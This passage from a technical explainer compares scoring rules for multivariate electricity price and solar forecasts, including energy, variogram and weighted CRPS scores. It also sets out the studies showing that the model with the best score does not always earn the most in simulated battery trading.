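The energy score compares whole days instead of totals. It has the same form as the distance form of the CRPS, but $X$, $X'$ and $y$ are now lists of 24 prices:

$$\mathrm{ES}(F,y)=\mathbb{E}\,\|X-y\|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\|X-X'\|.$$

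The distance $\|X-y\|$ is the square root of the sum of the 24 squared differences. The score is strictly proper if the prices have finite means. Because it compares every value and not just the sum, it revealed the weakness of the dummy model, which gives the same forecast for every currency.

The energy score reacts only slightly to errors in the dependence between hours. In the 24-hour example, its expected value is 32.9 for the correct joint forecast and 33.5 for the forecast with independent hours. The difference is 1.9%, while the score of the daily total differs by 19% between the same two forecasts.

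The energy score is proportional to the average CRPS over all weighted sums of the 24 hours whose squared weights add up to 1. These sums include the total, single hours, the evening minus the morning, and many arbitrary mixtures with positive and negative weights. An error that badly distorts the total has a much smaller effect on most of the other sums.

### The variogram score

The variogram score looks directly at the differences between hours. For each pair of hours, it compares the actual difference with the average difference in the forecast:

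$$\mathrm{VS}_p(F,y)=\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\Bigl(|y_i-y_j|^p-\mathbb{E}|X_i-X_j|^p\Bigr)^2.$$

The evaluator chooses the power $p$, usually 0.5 or 1, and the weights $w_{ij}$, which can give neighbouring hours more influence. If a forecast treats hours that move together as independent, its differences between hours are too large on average, and its score gets worse.

The table compares the scores in the 24-hour example. The variogram score here uses $p=1$ and is an average over all pairs of hours.

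| Joint forecast | Summed score | Score of the total | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 135.4 | 97.7 | 32.9 | 36.3 |
| Independent hours | 135.4 | 116.0 | 33.5 | 47.3 |
| Perfect correlation | 135.4 | 100.7 | 34.8 | 100.0 |

All three scores that depend on the joint distribution rank the correct forecast first. The score of the total ranks the forecast with perfect correlation second, while the energy and variogram scores rank the one with independence second. They do so because perfect correlation implies that the errors in all hours are identical, which leaves no uncertainty in the differences between hours.

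If a forecast is 20 euros too high in every hour, the differences between hours do not change, so the variogram score does not change either, although the forecast total is 480 euros too high. The score also uses only the average of each absolute difference raised to the power $p$, so different distributions can have the same score. It is therefore proper but not strictly proper, and an evaluator should use it together with the CRPS of the individual hours.

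Choi, Jang and colleagues measured these differences on real data in *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* (2026). They used forecasts from three general-purpose models on 14 tasks that included predicting weather, economic and epidemic data. They kept the 100 forecast values for each series and time step fixed and changed only which values belonged to the same path, so the CRPS for each series and time step stayed the same.

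In one study, replacing independent time steps with a simple pattern in which the correlation fades as the steps get further apart improved the energy score by 2.7% and the variogram score for pairs of time steps by 22%. The CRPS for the average of all series and steps fell from 0.229 to 0.199. A fixed, high correlation between neighbouring steps produced much of the improvement in the variogram score, so forecasters may not need to estimate the dependence very precisely.

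Linking the series to each other as well lowered the CRPS of the overall average slightly further, to 0.195. But when Choi and colleagues averaged the percentage improvements for each task, linking only the time steps gave a larger improvement, 10.3% against 6.6% for linking both. The choice between averaging scores and averaging skill scores can therefore affect comparisons of forecasts for totals as well as for hours.

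The scores can also rank real price forecasts differently. *Probabilistic intraday electricity price forecasting using generative machine learning* (Chen, Lerch and colleagues, 2025) forecasts how the price for one delivery hour develops in the German intraday market, where trading continues after the day-ahead auction. Each forecast path has ten prices between three hours and 30 minutes before delivery. One method adds past error paths to a point forecast, and another generates whole paths with a neural network.

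| Delivery between 8:00 and 19:00 | Past error paths | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 10.18 | 10.30 |
| Variogram score, $p=1$ | 34.06 | 33.46 |
| Variogram score, $p=0.5$ | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Dawid–Sebastiani score | 38.43 | 34.76 |

The Dawid–Sebastiani score uses only the averages and covariances of the forecast. Chen and colleagues conclude that the neural network captures the dependence between the ten prices better in these hours, while the method with past error paths has a smaller bias. Most of the differences are small, however, and in the remaining hours the method with past error paths also has better variogram scores.

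### Adding up scores of chosen summaries

An evaluator who cares about particular features of the day can score them directly. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general two-step method for doing this.

The evaluator first applies the same transformation to every forecast member and to the outcome, then scores the transformed forecast against the transformed outcome with a proper scoring rule. The transformation might select hour 19, add up the day's prices or find the highest one. The resulting score is proper because a forecaster who reports the true joint distribution for the day also reports the true distribution of any figure calculated from the day's prices. The score is usually not strictly proper, because different joint distributions can give the same distribution for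 that figure.

The second step, aggregation, adds up several such scores with fixed nonnegative weights, and the sum is also proper. One example is the summed score, which uses one transformation per hour. Another is the variogram score, which adds up squared errors for differences between pairs of hours.

For daily prices, an evaluator could add the score of the daily total to the sum of the hourly scores. In the 24-hour example, this gives 233.1 for the correct forecast, 236.1 for the forecast that assumes perfect correlation and 251.4 for the one that assumes independent hours. A forecast that is good for each hour but has the wrong dependence between hours would no longer tie with the correct forecast, and a flat forecast that gets only the total right would still score poorly.

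This combination can still miss important errors. With normal errors and equal hourly spreads, the distribution of the total depends only on the average correlation between hours. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5 for every pair, but a forecast assumes 0.9 within each half of the day and 0.13 between the halves. The average is still 0.5, so the forecast has the correct distribution for every hour and for the total. But it makes the standard deviation of the difference between the two halves 4.3 times too large, and the expected CRPS of that difference is 38.1 instead of 19.5. Someone who plans to buy electricity in one half of the day and sell it in the other, for example with a battery, would want to score this difference too.

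The weights also matter, because a sum of scores can put more emphasis on quantities with a larger scale, as Pic and colleagues warn. Volatile hours dominate the summed score in the same way. The total of 24 prices has a much larger score than any single hour, but if the evaluator divides that score by 24, it is only 4.07 in the example and hardly affects the sum.

Scoring small groups of neighbouring values can also make errors in the dependence between values easier to detect. Pic and colleagues simulated 400 dependent values on a 20-by-20 grid and compared the correct forecast with forecasts in which only the dependence was wrong. The energy score of the whole grid did not significantly separate the correct forecast from two that were too smooth or too rough. The average energy score of small square patches separated them significantly for every patch size tried, because neighbouring points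 depend on each other most strongly. With hourly prices, the patches could be blocks of a few consecutive hours.

### Solar radiation around midday

The choice of summary matters for solar power, for example. An operator sizing a battery needs to know how much energy arrives during long sunny periods, which depend on whether one sunny hour follows another.

Müller and Reuber (2020), in *A copula-based time series model for global horizontal irradiation*, modelled solar radiation reaching the ground in Siegen, Germany. They fitted their models to the years 2005–2011 and tested them on 2012–2018. Each model simulates 10,000 typical years without using weather forecasts.

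Their copulas treat extremes differently. The Gumbel copula allows very sunny hours to cluster, and the BB1 copula allows this for very dull hours too. Under a Gaussian copula, the chance that an extremely sunny hour follows another falls towards zero as the threshold for "extreme" rises. In the data, the corresponding figure for noon and 1 p.m. was about 0.81, so the Gaussian copula misses this strong clustering.

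The models in the table link the hours within a day, and some also link neighbouring days through the noon hour. The fixed-pattern model takes its daily totals from the Gumbel model with linked days but spreads each total over the day in a fixed shape. All scores are relative to a benchmark that draws randomly from the historical years.

| Model | Hourly CRPS | Weekly total | Midday sum | Variogram score |
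|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed daily pattern | 0.886 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 1.090 |
| Gaussian, separate days | 0.859 | 0.879 | 0.888 | 0.843 |
| Gaussian, linked days | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.884 | 0.843 |
| Gumbel, linked days | 0.858 | 0.853 | 0.874 | 0.841 |
| BB1, linked days | 0.859 | 0.839 | 0.884 | 0.844 |

The copula models do not differ significantly in hourly CRPS. When the weekly total is scored, models that link neighbouring days do better, and BB1 is significantly the best.

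The midday sum is the total radiation from hour 10 to hour 15 if the radiation in every one of these hours exceeds 80% of its estimated upper limit, and zero otherwise. The Gumbel models forecast this sum significantly better than the others because they allow long runs of bright hours. Although the score concentrates on sunny days, it avoids the forecaster's dilemma because days that miss the condition stay in the evaluation and the same rule applies to the forecast and the outcome.

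The fixed-pattern model, which gives every day the same hourly shape, has exactly the same weekly score as the Gumbel model because their daily totals are identical. But its hourly CRPS is 3% higher, and its variogram score for the hours around midday is 30% higher and worse than the historical benchmark's.

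## Hours that matter for a decision

Some users of a price forecast need to know the prices in only a few hours of the day. A battery owner who buys electricity in one hour and sells it in a later one earns the difference between the two prices. Forecasts for the other 22 hours matter only if they change which two hours the owner picks. Researchers therefore often use battery trading to test whether forecasts with a lower CRPS earn traders more money.

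### One day's trade

Lipiecki and Weron simulate a battery that stores 1 megawatt-hour and loses 5% of the energy when charging and 5% when discharging. To sell 0.95 megawatt-hours, the trader has to buy 1/0.95, or about 1.05. Each round trip also costs 25 euros for wear, maintenance and investment.

The trader first looks at the median forecasts $m_h$ for all 24 hours and picks the buying hour $b$ and the later selling hour $s$ with the highest predicted profit,

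$$0.95\,m_s-\frac{m_b}{0.95}-25.$$

If this is negative for every pair, the trader stays out of the auction that day. Otherwise the trader sets two limits from the quantiles. With bids at the 90% level, the buying limit is the 95% quantile for hour $b$ and the selling limit is the 5% quantile for hour $s$. With bids at the 50% level, the limits are the 75% and 25% quantiles. The exchange links the two orders and executes both or neither. If both go through, the trader pays the auction price for hour $b$ and receives the auction price for hour $s$, whatever the limits were.

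For 20 April 2024 in Germany, TabPFN-3's forecasts led to buying in hour 15 and selling in hour 21. To see how the limits work, suppose the forecasts for these hours were normal with means of 20 and 110 euros and standard deviations of 15 and 20 euros. The predicted profit is then 104.5 − 21.1 − 25 = 58.4 euros.

| Bids | Buying limit | Selling limit | Profit if prices are 35 and 105 | Profit if prices are 60 and 70 |
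|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | none | none | 37.9 | −21.7 |
| 90% level | 44.7 | 77.1 | 37.9 | 0 |
| 50% level | 30.1 | 96.5 | 0 | 0 |

Limits protect the trader from a loss when the two prices turn out close, but tight limits also block good trades, as happened on the first of these two days.

The CRPS rewards a lot of accuracy that this trader never uses. If all 24 forecasts were 20 euros too high, the CRPS would be far worse, but the trader would choose the same hours, and the predicted profit would fall by only 2 euros. With unlimited bids, hardly any trades would change.

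An hour's price can also be hard to forecast even when the trading decision for that hour is easy. Price shocks peak in the early evening, so those hours have some of the highest CRPS values. But when Hirsch and Ziel (2026) scored forecasts of each hour's price rank within the day in *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies*, the rank of hour 19 (counting from 0) was the easiest to forecast. They presume this is because hour 19 is usually the most expensive.

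### Five years in three markets

Lipiecki and Weron tested nine variants of five general-purpose model families, without retraining, on prices in Germany, Poland and Spain for all 1,826 days from 2021 to 2025. They compared them with two specialist models, a linear regression and a Johnson's SU network. The three TabPFN variants had a significantly lower daily CRPS than the network in every market.

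The German profits, in euros over the five years, rank the models differently. TabPFN-TS-3 is the TabPFN variant adapted to time series.

| | TabPFN-3 | TabPFN-TS-3 | Chronos-2 | Specialist network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS (€/MWh) | 9.15 | 9.33 | 11.80 | 10.70 |
| Unlimited bids | 131,919 | 132,716 | 129,689 | 130,434 |
| 90% level | 121,026 | 125,903 | 122,257 | 122,825 |
| 80% level | 108,730 | 114,705 | 111,972 | 114,197 |
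| 70% level | 99,013 | 105,989 | 103,184 | 104,520 |
| 60% level | 90,787 | 94,907 | 93,867 | 95,842 |
| 50% level | 80,768 | 85,416 | 85,528 | 86,123 |

TabPFN-3 has a 14% lower CRPS than the network but earns more only with unlimited bids, and then by 1%. When the trader sets limits, the network earns more, by 7% at the 50% level. Even Chronos-2, whose CRPS is 29% higher than TabPFN-3's, earns more than TabPFN-3 with every kind of limited bid. TabPFN-TS-3 earns more than the network down to the 70% level and less at 60%.

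In Poland, with unlimited bids and at the 90% level, TabPFN-3 earns more than the network, but it earns less at 80% and below. In Spain, the two earn almost the same at 90%, and the network earns 18% more at 50%.

Profits also vary much less than scores. In Germany the worst CRPS among the eleven models is 77% higher than the best, while the highest profit with unlimited bids is only 9% above the lowest. Even a model with inaccurate price forecasts can predict that electricity will be cheap in the early afternoon and expensive in the evening.

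The number of completed trades suggests why the network does well with limits. If both forecasts are calibrated, bids at the 80% level should succeed on 80–81% of the days on which the trader bids, provided the errors in the two hours are not negatively correlated. With unlimited bids, the trader traded on about 93% of days, so bids at the 80% level should succeed on about 74–75% of all days. The network's bids succeeded on 1,346 days, or 74%. TabPFN-3's succeeded less often, which suggests that its limits in the trading hours were too tight.

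### When a wrong forecast earns more

Hirsch and Ziel argue that profits from quantile bids are a poor way to judge forecasts, because a forecaster can raise them by misreporting. The expected profit is the probability that both bids succeed times the average profit when they do. A forecast that is too wide loosens the price limits on both bids, so more trades go through, each earning slightly less on average. When the price difference is large compared with the uncertainty, the extra trades add more profit than the lower average takes away.

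One of their simulated cases has average prices of 50 euros in the buying hour and 100 in the selling hour, both normal with a standard deviation of 10. Leaving out charging losses and costs, and assuming that the two prices are independent, the expected profits at the 50% level are:

| Forecast | Chance that both bids succeed | Average profit if they do | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 56% | 58.5 | 32.9 |
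| Twice the true spread | 83% | 53.5 | 44.5 |

Doubling the spread raises the expected profit by 35%, although it makes the expected CRPS 16% worse. It can instead lower the profit when the price difference is small and the uncertainty is large, because the looser limits then allow trades that lose money.

Quantile bids also don't depend on how prices in the two hours move together. Two calibrated bids at the 50% level both succeed 56% of the time if the prices are independent, but only 50% of the time if they are perfectly correlated, because a high price in both hours blocks the purchase and a low price in both blocks the sale. The strategy therefore completes fewer trades when prices are correlated, even though correlation makes the trade safer by reducing how much the price difference varies.

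Lipiecki and Weron cite this work and acknowledge that their profits are not a proper score. Their results show which model would have earned most under these particular bidding rules, but not that the network describes prices better for a cautious trader. They also don't show that cautious bids are a good idea, since every model earned most with unlimited bids. Limiting bids did avoid large losses and generally raised the average profit per completed trade.

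Hirsch and Ziel then consider a trader who has a joint forecast for the whole day, bids without limits and chooses the trade with the highest expected profit. For this trader, no forecast can beat the true distribution on average, because the true distribution identifies the best trade, but many wrong forecasts can tie with it. For a battery that charges in one hour, any forecast that puts the lowest and highest average prices in the right hours leads to the same trade as the true distribution, even if it is wrong about the hours in between. The same forecast may do very badly for a battery that needs four hours to charge.

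Total profit can again be a misleading measure for a trader who wants to limit losses. Hirsch and Ziel compared seven models on German prices from the end of 2018 to 2023, using a 10 megawatt-hour battery. When the trader maximised expected profit, the models with the best CRPS earned the most. When the trader maximised the average profit over the worst 10% or 25% of outcomes, a linear regression that resamples its past errors earned the most, although its CRPS was 13.5, against 10.8 for the best models.

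This regression understated the risk. At the 10% setting, the day's return should fall below the model's worst-case threshold on 10% of days, but it did so on about 32%. The trader had asked for caution, but the trades were riskier than they looked. Such trades pay off on average, which probably explains the high total.

### Choosing a model by its results in the trading hours

If only a few hours matter, it seems natural to judge models on those hours. Serafin and Uniejewski (2024), in *Ranking probabilistic forecasting models with different loss functions*, tested this on German prices from 2015 to 2023. They built nine probabilistic models on top of the same kind of point forecast. For each day, they picked the model that had done best over the previous 30 days and traded on its forecast. They repeated this with six ways of deciding which model had done best:

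- the pinball loss averaged over all hours and 99 quantile levels
- the pinball loss of the two quantiles used as limits
- the pinball loss of the buying limit alone
- the pinball loss of the selling limit alone
- the coverage of the forecast interval in all 24 hours
- the coverage in the trading hours, meaning how often the buying price was below its limit and the selling price above its limit on the same day

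Using coverage in the trading hours as the criterion gave the highest average profit per megawatt-hour at almost every bid level from 50% to 98%. Among the four criteria based on the pinball loss, the average loss over all hours did best, especially between the 50% and 70% levels.

Two features of the study help explain the first result. The criterion measures whether both bids would have succeeded, which matters a lot in this simulation because the exchange does not link the two orders. If only one goes through, the battery starts the next day full or empty, and the trader must place an extra order at whatever price the market sets. The nine models also have similar central forecasts, so they differ mainly in the width and shape of their distributions. Coverage detects those differences, but it would not identify a model with better central forecasts.

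The criterion isn't a proper score either. Serafin and Uniejewski's description could mean that the best model is the one with the most successes, which would favour wide forecasts, or the one whose success rate is closest to the stated level, which would favour calibration.

The second result is evidence against very narrow scores. The loss at the two limits measures exactly the quantiles that the trader uses, but 30 days give only 60 such values, compared with more than 71,000 for all hours and levels. The larger set is strongly correlated, so it contains much less information than 71,000 independent values would, but the broad average is probably still a steadier guide to which model will do well tomorrow.

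*Combining predictive distributions of electricity prices* (Nitka and Weron, 2023) examines whether forecasts tuned to the CRPS also lead to the best bids. The study used the German forecasts of Marcjasz and colleagues for 554 days up to the end of 2020 and combined them either with equal weights or with CRPS learning, which sets the weights from past scores. The best combination, which used CRPS learning, had a half-scale CRPS of 1.259, against 1.269 for the same models with equal weights. It scored significantly better than every other forecast in the study, but bids based on it earned less than bids based on the equally weighted version. Bids based on equal weights also earned more in most other comparisons, particularly at the lower bid levels.

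Nitka and Weron suggest that the cause lies in the few lowest percentiles, where equal weights did better, and in the price falls early in the Covid pandemic. This explanation is doubtful because the bids never use a quantile below the 5% level, and the low bid levels, where equal weights gained most, use quantiles near 25% and 75%. Another possible explanation comes from Hirsch and Ziel's argument. In the one hour that Nitka and Weron illustrate, the equally weighted forecast runs from 21 to 42 euros and the CRPS-tuned one from 24 to 38. If equal weights usually gave wider forecasts, more of their bids would have succeeded.

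### Forecasting the profit itself

A trader can also forecast the profit of each possible trade as a distribution and score that forecast. Weron and Maciejowska (2026), in *From electricity prices to profits*, did this for German and Spanish prices from 2022 to 2024. A day has 276 pairs of a buying hour and a later selling hour, and for each pair they turned the joint price forecast into an ensemble of profits. The trader chose the pair with the highest median profit and traded only if the probability of a loss was below a threshold.

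The methods differ in how they link the hours. The quantile regression method forecasts each hour separately and assumes the hours are independent. The others add the 24 errors from a past day to the day's 24 point forecasts, so that each ensemble member keeps a realistic pattern across the day. The table shows results for Germany, and its last column gives the profit as a share of what a trader with perfect foresight would earn, when each trade costs 40 euros.

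| Method | Hourly CRPS | CRPS of profit, average of all pairs | Share of perfect-foresight profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression, independent hours | 16.23 | 16.08 | 81.0% |
| Errors from repeated random splits of the data | 16.42 | 14.32 | 85.5% |
| Errors from the most recent 182 days | 16.74 | 15.49 | 81.4% |
| Errors on the data used to fit the model | 18.67 | 15.67 | 83.8% |

Quantile regression has the best hourly CRPS and the lowest profit of the four. The method in the last row has a 15% higher hourly CRPS but earns more. Assuming independence makes the forecast of a price difference too wide. For example, if two prices each have a standard deviation of 20 euros and their correlation is 0.5, their difference has a standard deviation of 20 euros, but a forecast that assumes independence gives 28 euros. In the study, quantile regression's 95% intervals for profit contained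 97.3% of the outcomes.

The CRPS of the profit forecast is a better guide to earnings than the hourly CRPS, though not a perfect one, as the last two rows show. It is also a proper score if the evaluator averages it over all pairs or fixes the pair in advance.

The distribution matters mainly when skipping some days is more profitable than trading every day. Without the 40-euro cost, a trader with perfect foresight would trade on 99.9% of days, and in Germany a simple point forecast earns 90.4% of the maximum, compared with 90.9% for the best joint forecast. With the cost, that trader would trade on only 80% of days, and the point forecast earns 83.0%, compared with 85.5% for the joint forecast.

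Weron and Maciejowska report each method's profit at the loss threshold that turned out best for it in the test period, which no trader could have known in advance. This probably overstates the profits of all the methods with a threshold. But the lead of the method with random splits doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. In Germany, this method or its simpler version earned the most at every threshold except the strictest.

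Hirsch and Ziel propose a different check. Each model chooses a trade, and then all the models forecast the profit from that trade. If another model forecasts the profit significantly better, the first model chose its trade using a poor estimate of the risk. In their results, the models with the best CRPS also gave the best profit forecasts for the trades that other models chose. The check found this problem in the linear regression that had earned the most under the cautious setting.

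These studies agree that the model with the best hourly CRPS often does not earn the most, but they disagree about what to use instead. Serafin and Uniejewski select models by a criterion tied to the bids and judge that criterion by profit. Hirsch and Ziel reject profits from quantile bids as a way to judge forecasts and argue that the dependence between hours matters, a point that Weron and Maciejowska's results support. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the bidding rules. Better scores are more closely associated with higher profits when traders bid without limits than when success depends on two quantiles.

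### Weighting hours and quantiles by use

Another option is to keep the CRPS but give some hours, prices or quantile levels more weight than others. Matheson and Winkler suggested this when they introduced the score, noting that an experimenter might give more weight to the values of particular interest, according to *Weighted scoring rules*, a page of the scoringrules software documentation.

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, developed two versions:

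$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w(x)\bigl(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{x\ge y\}\bigr)^2dx \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2\int_0^1 v(\alpha)\,\rho_\alpha\bigl(Q(\alpha),y\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

The first formula gives each price $x$ a nonnegative weight $w(x)$, and the second gives each quantile level $\alpha$ a nonnegative weight $v(\alpha)$. If all weights are 1, both formulas give the ordinary CRPS.

Reporting the true distribution gives the lowest expected penalty at every price and every quantile level. This remains true when each penalty is multiplied by a fixed nonnegative weight, so both weighted versions of the score are proper.

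If the weight depends on the outcome, the argument fails and the forecaster's dilemma returns. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) explains that the two weighted versions were developed to avoid this problem. Gneiting and Ranjan contrast them with an earlier weighted test that forecasters could exploit by hedging.

The two versions can give the same forecast very different scores. For the five-member forecast for hour 19 and an actual price of 130 euros, counting only prices above 100 euros gives a score of 19.6. Counting only quantile levels above 80% gives 0.4, because the forecast quantile at those levels is 140 euros, close to the actual price.

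*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) considers quantile weights generally less useful because they focus on parts of the forecast distribution instead of particular outcomes. This argument suits a factory that stops production whenever the price exceeds 150 euros, which should weight prices around 150. But quantile weights are better for a trader who sets limits at the 10% and 90% quantiles, because that trader acts on parts of the distribution.

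Fixed weights for hours also keep the score proper. For a battery, an hour's weight could be the share of days in earlier years on which that hour was the best for buying or selling. In the earlier example, where model A leads in the calm hours and model B in the four peak hours, B's summed score was 2.3% lower. If the peak hours get half the total weight, B's weighted score is 17% lower than A's (3.75 against 4.50). A is the better model for a company that buys only in the calm hours.

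Using each model's own forecast to choose its hours creates a problem, because the evaluator then scores different models in different hours. Hirsch and Ziel point out that battery trading weights the distribution in a way that depends on the forecast itself, which the theory of weighted scores does not cover. An evaluator can avoid this by using one reference forecast, published before the auction, to choose the two hours for every model. The weights then depend only on information available in advance.

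### Objections to weighting by use

Weighting a score helps it measure what the user needs, because a general average can hide an advantage in the part of the forecast that someone relies on. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) calls the threshold-weighted CRPS the most widely used score of its kind. It also describes a comparison in which a weighted squared error showed that meteorologists predicted temperature extremes better than automated guidance did.

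One objection is that the right weights differ between users. A forecast provider with many customers can't choose one set that suits them all, and a company's own needs change when it buys a larger battery. Hirsch and Ziel think the case for judging forecasts only by the decisions they lead to is strongest when the use is stable. If the use may change, they prefer a general strictly proper score, because a forecast that does well on it should be useful for many purposes.

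Narrow weights also leave less data for comparing forecasts, and profits are even noisier. With unlimited bids in Germany, TabPFN-3 earned 1,485 euros more than the network over five years, or about 0.81 euros a day. If the daily difference in profit has a standard deviation of 20 euros and is uncorrelated from day to day, the standard error of the total difference is about 855 euros, and the lead is only 1.7 standard errors. Lipiecki and Weron advise caution about the exact order of closely related models.

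An evaluator who picks the weights after seeing the results can often find some that favour a preferred model. Lipiecki and Weron compare models in three markets with six kinds of bid, which makes 18 contests. TabPFN-TS-3 wins nine, the specialist network eight and TabPFN-3 one, although TabPFN-3 has the lowest CRPS in all three markets. An evaluator could therefore support any of these models by choosing the market and the kind of bid. Writing down the weights, bidding rules and loss threshold before the test period removes this freedom. Reporting the unweighted CRPS as well lets other users judge the model for their own purposes.
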